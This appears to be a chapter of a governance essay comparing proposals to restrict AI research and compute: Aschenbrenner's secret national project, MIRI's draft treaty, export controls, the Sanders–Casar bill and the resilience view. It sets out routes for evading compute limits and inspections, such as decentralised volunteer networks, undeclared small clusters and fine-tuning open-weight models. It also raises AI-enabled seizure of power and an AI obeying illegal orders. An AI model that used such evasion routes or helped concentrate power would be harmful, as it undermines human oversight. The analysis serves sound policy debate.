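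*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper from a workshop on AI governance, explains that regulators like to focus on large clusters because they are easy to detect and only a few organisations own them. Critics of decentralised training fear that it removes both advantages. If people can train dangerous models on thousands of scattered machines, a government that inspects data centres will miss those models, and careful developers may see little reason to slow down.

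Whether the fear is justified depends on where the limit is set. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. No decentralised network is near that. Some advocates of a halt propose a treaty with a much lower threshold. If it were 10^24 operations, for example, a training run using only about twice as much compute as Covenant-72B would exceed it.

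Home computers could reach that level too. Pluralis-8B's contributors averaged about 2.3 × 10^13 operations a second each. At that rate, fewer than 2,000 contributors could do 10^24 operations in nine months, and data centre inspections would not detect them. Matching Grok 4's training compute in the same time would take almost a million contributors, not counting the efficiency lost as the network grows. Nobody has shown that a network of either size would work.

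Sceptics answer that clusters will stay far ahead, and the numbers support this as long as the clusters keep growing. But if an enforced halt stopped frontier runs at the size of Grok 4 and decentralised runs kept growing fivefold a year, the decentralised runs would reach that size in a little over four years. At twentyfold a year, they would reach it in less than two and a half. A halt could also drive engineers and money into the decentralised networks.

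Growth may be slower than that. A network with no more machines than Folding@home would never reach that scale. A government strong enough to stop the largest companies could also restrict sales of powerful chips, and a project that recruits strangers online can't easily hide from investigators. Decentralised training is therefore weak evidence that no slowdown could ever be enforced. It is better evidence that a slowdown based only on inspecting large data centres would become less effective each year, since better algorithms and chips also increase what a small network can achieve.

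A group that wanted to evade a limit today would find it easier to start from an open-weight model. INTELLECT-2 openly improved Alibaba's model, using far less computing than training one from scratch. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are much more capable than anything a decentralised network has produced. A limit that covered only the first stage of training would not apply to further training of an existing model, even in a single rented cluster.

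## Two proposals to close access: a national project and an international ban

A government that limits large training runs would soon have to restrict research too, because better methods reduce the compute needed to get the same results. Two plans would restrict both research and compute, for opposite reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should guard its discoveries so that it builds superintelligence first. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, want governments to suppress the same discoveries so that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe.

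### Aschenbrenner's national project

Aschenbrenner set out his plan in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AI could match human researchers by about 2027, after which perhaps a hundred million copies would do a decade's research in a year. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage, and that China could still build it first.

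"The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the American government will take charge of AI development between late 2026 and 2028. The leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the large cloud companies and the state. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The essay presents this mainly as a forecast, but also considers every alternative worse, arguing that a start-up can't keep out foreign spies and that competition would stop it from pausing for safety. By early December 2026 the government had restricted access to some models, but the laboratories were still private companies.

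The plan depends on secrecy. In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner distinguished a model's weights from "algorithmic secrets", the methods for building it. He argued that the theft of weights would be most dangerous just before an intelligence explosion, because a country that stole an automated researcher could start its own explosion at once, even from far behind. He thought methods needed protection years earlier, since laboratories were already inventing the ones that would matter.

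He estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold each year, so a two-year lead in methods is worth about ten times as much compute, and a four-year lead about a hundred times. RAND, an American research organisation, uses a similar annual figure. It also warns that methods are harder to protect than weights, because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation.

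Aschenbrenner wants data centres with no connection to outside networks, guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. He accepts that security might slow each laboratory by 10%, but thinks the country would be better off keeping a slightly smaller lead than letting rivals steal all of it.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is from 1940, when Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made an error in their own measurement and turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their bomb project. But secrecy worked partly because Fermi's paper would have corrected the Germans' error. When OpenAI withheld the method behind o1, several Chinese teams built similar models within about four months,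 and DeepSeek then published its method. Aschenbrenner could reply that OpenAI's security was poor, but a simple method is hard to keep secret once rivals know it works.

He also expected open models to fall much further behind as the leading laboratories stopped publishing. Most measurements in 2026 still put the lag at four to seven months, though the gap with the laboratories' unreleased models is probably larger.

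### What the project would do to openness

The national project would stop publishing the most important training methods, because publishing one would help a rival as much as letting its spies steal it. In a footnote responding to people who want to "open-source everything", Aschenbrenner argues that China would get superintelligence for free, build more data centres than the United States and use superintelligence less cautiously, while terrorists and rogue states would get new weapons of mass destruction. He would still allow the release of models a couple of years behind the frontier, to spread the benefits, though this would make the lag of open models several times as long as it is today.

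Private companies would lose control of frontier computing during the emergency, though they could develop civilian products afterwards. Aschenbrenner compares this to Boeing, which built bombers for the government and then applied what it had learned to the 707 airliner. He has little interest in public compute for universities, and thinks people who propose a cloud with a few hundred million dollars' worth of computing for academics misunderstand the kind of problem superintelligence poses.

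Aschenbrenner quotes Andreessen, who shared his low opinion of the laboratories' security, as assuming that China gets "nightly downloads" of all American AI research. A supporter of open research could use the same assumption to argue against secrecy, because if China already has everything, secrecy mostly keeps discoveries from American universities and smaller companies. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this when he jokes that laboratories share their advances with Chinese researchers but not with American ones. His case for secrecy therefore depends on security improving enough to stop the leaks.

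### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In Aschenbrenner's plan, these export controls and secrecy reinforce each other. If the controls left a Chinese developer with a third of an American rival's chips, being two years behind in methods would widen the gap another tenfold, as if the developer had only a thirtieth of the chips. By the same arithmetic, a leak of one year's worth of methods would cancel a threefold disadvantage in chips, so he thinks it makes little sense to control chips while neglecting secrets.

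The original controls left a large gap, because Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department tried to close it with a November 2026 rule on data centres abroad. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the rule restricts exports to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia. Exporters also need licences to ship chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

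The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. The Commerce and Justice Departments have been investigating since 2024 whether the company diverted Nvidia chips to China. The administration was also divided over how strictly to control such sales.

None of this restricts publication. But Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models, so a rule that takes compute away from Moonshot also affects the American universities and start-ups that use its models. Aschenbrenner does not expect chip controls to be enough for long, because he thinks China could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States.

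### Whether a national project would provoke rivals

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country that announces a race for decisive military power gives its rivals a reason to race too, and may give them a reason to attack. If a state sees that a rival is close to lasting dominance, they expect that state to sabotage the rival's project, by hacking if possible and by striking its data centres if necessary.

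The project would be vulnerable to sabotage from the start. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that existing supply chains could let China hide surveillance or sabotage equipment inside American data centres. Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years, and factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. The government would therefore have to delay the project or build it with parts it could not fully trust.

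Aschenbrenner replies that rivals will race regardless. He would also offer them a deal modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively, and in return other countries would give up their own projects. The offer has the same weakness that Bostrom found in OpenAI's promise to share its final result. China would have to decide before the United States had superintelligence, and after that nobody could make the United States keep its promises.

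His first reply is stronger, and *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* supports it. Its author once feared that announcing advances would speed up a race, but he now expects rivals to go as fast as they can whatever the United States announces. He also doubts that secrecy would fool them, since the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. As a compromise, he proposes telling the public what the latest systems can do. Rivals would learn something from this, but much less than from the weights or the training method.

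### MIRI's draft treaty

The MIRI plan would halt the race altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft agreement with fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the halt could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the control problem. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt.

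Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits training compute instead of ability:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
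| Training with less than 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| Owning more than 16 H100s' worth of connected chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many operations as the highest limit would allow, and even GPT-4 took about twenty times as many. Covenant-72B would have fallen just below the limit, but its scattered participants would have needed inspectors.

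Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip rule would affect few private individuals. Someone with an undeclared cluster just below the limit could train small models freely, since 10^22 operations would take about a week at a realistic speed, but training a prohibited model with 10^24 operations would take two years.

Companies would keep their chips and could still run existing models, but inspectors and cameras would monitor the facilities. Inspectors might also slow the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than answering users does. Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips from members, and a country that withdrew would have to give up its large clusters.

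### Why the treaty would ban publication

The proposed ban's compute limits would not hold for long if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the 10^24 limit would match Grok 4 in under six years, and a run below the reporting threshold would match it in about ten. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong. The trend would probably slow without large experiments, but a single discovery can bring years of progress at once. The transformer, by the same estimate, reduced the compute needed by a factor of seven.

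The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training on scattered machines, and more efficient AI chips. An international body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. The ban would cover publishing, teaching, funding and hosting prohibited research as well as conducting it. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialised uses would remain legal.

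The closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment someone discovers it, even in a private laboratory. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on AI research would affect far more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

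Open weights would be restricted less than open research. The proposal acknowledges that nobody can recall published models, so people could keep using them. The chip rule would still affect who could run them, because it also requires monitoring for any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. GLM-5.3 fits within that limit at one byte per weight, while Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would exceed it even at half a byte. Developers could release new weights only for models within the training limits.

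The treaty's limit on further training may be too loose. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1, which was far better at mathematics and programming. At the speed assumed earlier for Grok 4, those chip-hours come to about 2 × 10^23 operations. The treaty would allow similar training with half as many operations if inspectors approved the methods.

### Monitoring and evasion

The strongest practical argument for the treaty is that large clusters, which need a lot of power, are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect data centres with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

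Research is harder to monitor than chips. The draft proposes interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, auditors inside some companies, and protection and asylum for whistleblowers. A government could also demand to inspect a suspected site within 24 hours, if both the United States and China agreed. This is a serious weakness, because either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have its own spies, and the draft relies heavily on them. Even so, according to the draft, a few people with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different approach to AI without anyone noticing. Volunteers could also use published methods for decentralised training, though at a much smaller scale than a frontier laboratory.

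If inspections and sanctions failed, the draft would let members hack, seize or bomb the offending data centres, including those in countries that never signed. The proposal states explicitly that the treaty's power to deter depends on this. The ban therefore carries some of the same danger of war as Aschenbrenner's project, although its attacks would have agreed limits and members would promise not to retaliate.

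The treaty lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. That reasoning is already out of date, since METR has found that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's doubling in speed. If members allowed models this capable to keep running, they would also have to check that nobody was using them for prohibited research, and Scher and colleagues had warned that this kind of monitoring would be more intrusive and might prove impossible. A model that needs a large cluster would at least run in a monitored facility, but one as small as GLM-5.3 might not.

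The ban's proponents concede that neither the United States nor China was ready to sign it, and they suggest starting with joint declarations, hotlines and exchanges of information. They also propose export controls on chips, which would serve Aschenbrenner's race as well as their ban. A secret national project would undermine the ban, because China could not trust an American register of chips if it suspected that some were missing from it.

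### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill for a domestic ban on 23 September 2026. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

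Current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill. Cappelletti gives it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The definition of superintelligence leaves the new department to decide much of what counts. AI already exceeds most people at many mental tasks, so "human cognitive ability" could mean almost anything without a list of tasks and a standard of comparison. The part about destroying humanity is clearer, but regulators could hardly test for it safely. MIRI's compute limits are cruder but much easier to enforce.

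If approval to deploy a model also covers publishing its weights, the bill would be hardest on open developers, for the same reason as SB 1047. Its effect on research papers depends on what the department counts as development. The bill cannot bind Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Supporters can reply that a country is more convincing when it asks others to halt if it has already done so itself.

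### Who would hold the authority

Both proposals would leave decisions about AI to very few people. Aschenbrenner argues that this will happen anyway and that it is safer for an elected government to hold such power than a company. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries, while OpenAI's special governance structure collapsed when first tested. He wants Congress to be involved and the Senate to confirm the project's leaders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to stop the project from training a new model, and a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.

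One of Aschenbrenner's own footnotes weakens this argument. He warns that the head of an AI company could seize power without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president whose soldiers and officials are AI systems could do the same, and an AI system might not refuse an illegal order. Such a leader could ignore a board, so legal checks would have to come early, while the project still depended on many people.

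MIRI's treaty would give the United States and China a veto over everyone else's AI research, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse its monitoring. They reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling the first superintelligence. This is a good reply as long as the ban works, because the power to stop research is much weaker than the power to command millions of AI researchers. If one of the two governments cheated successfully, it would have the only advanced AI in the world, and the treaty would keep everyone else from catching up.

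Under both plans, outsiders could not check the decisions, which may be the worst feature for people who want access to stay open. *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares four ways to handle research during a managed slowdown, from complete openness to a complete halt, and recommends complete openness. Covert projects would probably learn the methods from open research too, but outside scientists could examine the arguments that a new system is safe. On this view, international control of compute could make open research less dangerous, but neither Aschenbrenner nor MIRI proposes combining the two.

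### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think neither proposal is justified. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through society. A laboratory can improve a model quickly, but others must turn it into a product, and hospitals, courts and factories must then change how they work before they benefit. Electric power took about forty years to raise factory productivity much, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, which would give governments time to notice harm and respond.

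Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that trying to keep AI from spreading makes society more fragile, because the restrictions must hold everywhere even as the cost of training falls, and because they leave everyone dependent on a few models that may share the same flaws. They prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. They recommend stronger defences against hacking and biological threats, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and competition that includes open models.

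| Plan | Publishing research | Open weights | Private compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Stops for the most valuable methods | Models a couple of years behind the frontier | Frontier companies merge into the project, with civilian uses later |
| MIRI's treaty | Illegal for much work on general-purpose AI | Existing models stay, and new ones must be small | Owners keep their chips, but inspectors monitor larger clusters |
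| Sanders–Casar bill | Depends on how the new department defines development | Could need federal approval | Companies pause their most advanced work, then need approval to deploy it |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Stays open | Stay legal | Stays private, with more competition |

Slow adoption does not protect against people who have no reason to wait. A hospital may spend years testing an AI system, but a criminal can try one on the day it comes out, and GLM-5.3 spread advanced hacking ability within five months of that ability first appearing in a closed model. Scher and colleagues add that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, may be so cheap, and defences so expensive, that no amount of preparation would be enough. Like Alexander's case for waiting, Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is more convincing for hacking than for biological weapons.

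An intelligence explosion is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor because it could happen inside a company that adopts its own models at once, without having to persuade customers or redesign factories. METR's finding suggests that Anthropic has begun to adopt its models this way. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that even a superhuman researcher would need experiments, and that a clever system in a laboratory has little power until people give it control of something important. That reply depends on people being careful about what they hand over, and it is least reassuring if a government builds the system in secret and connects it to its armed forces, as Aschenbrenner expects.
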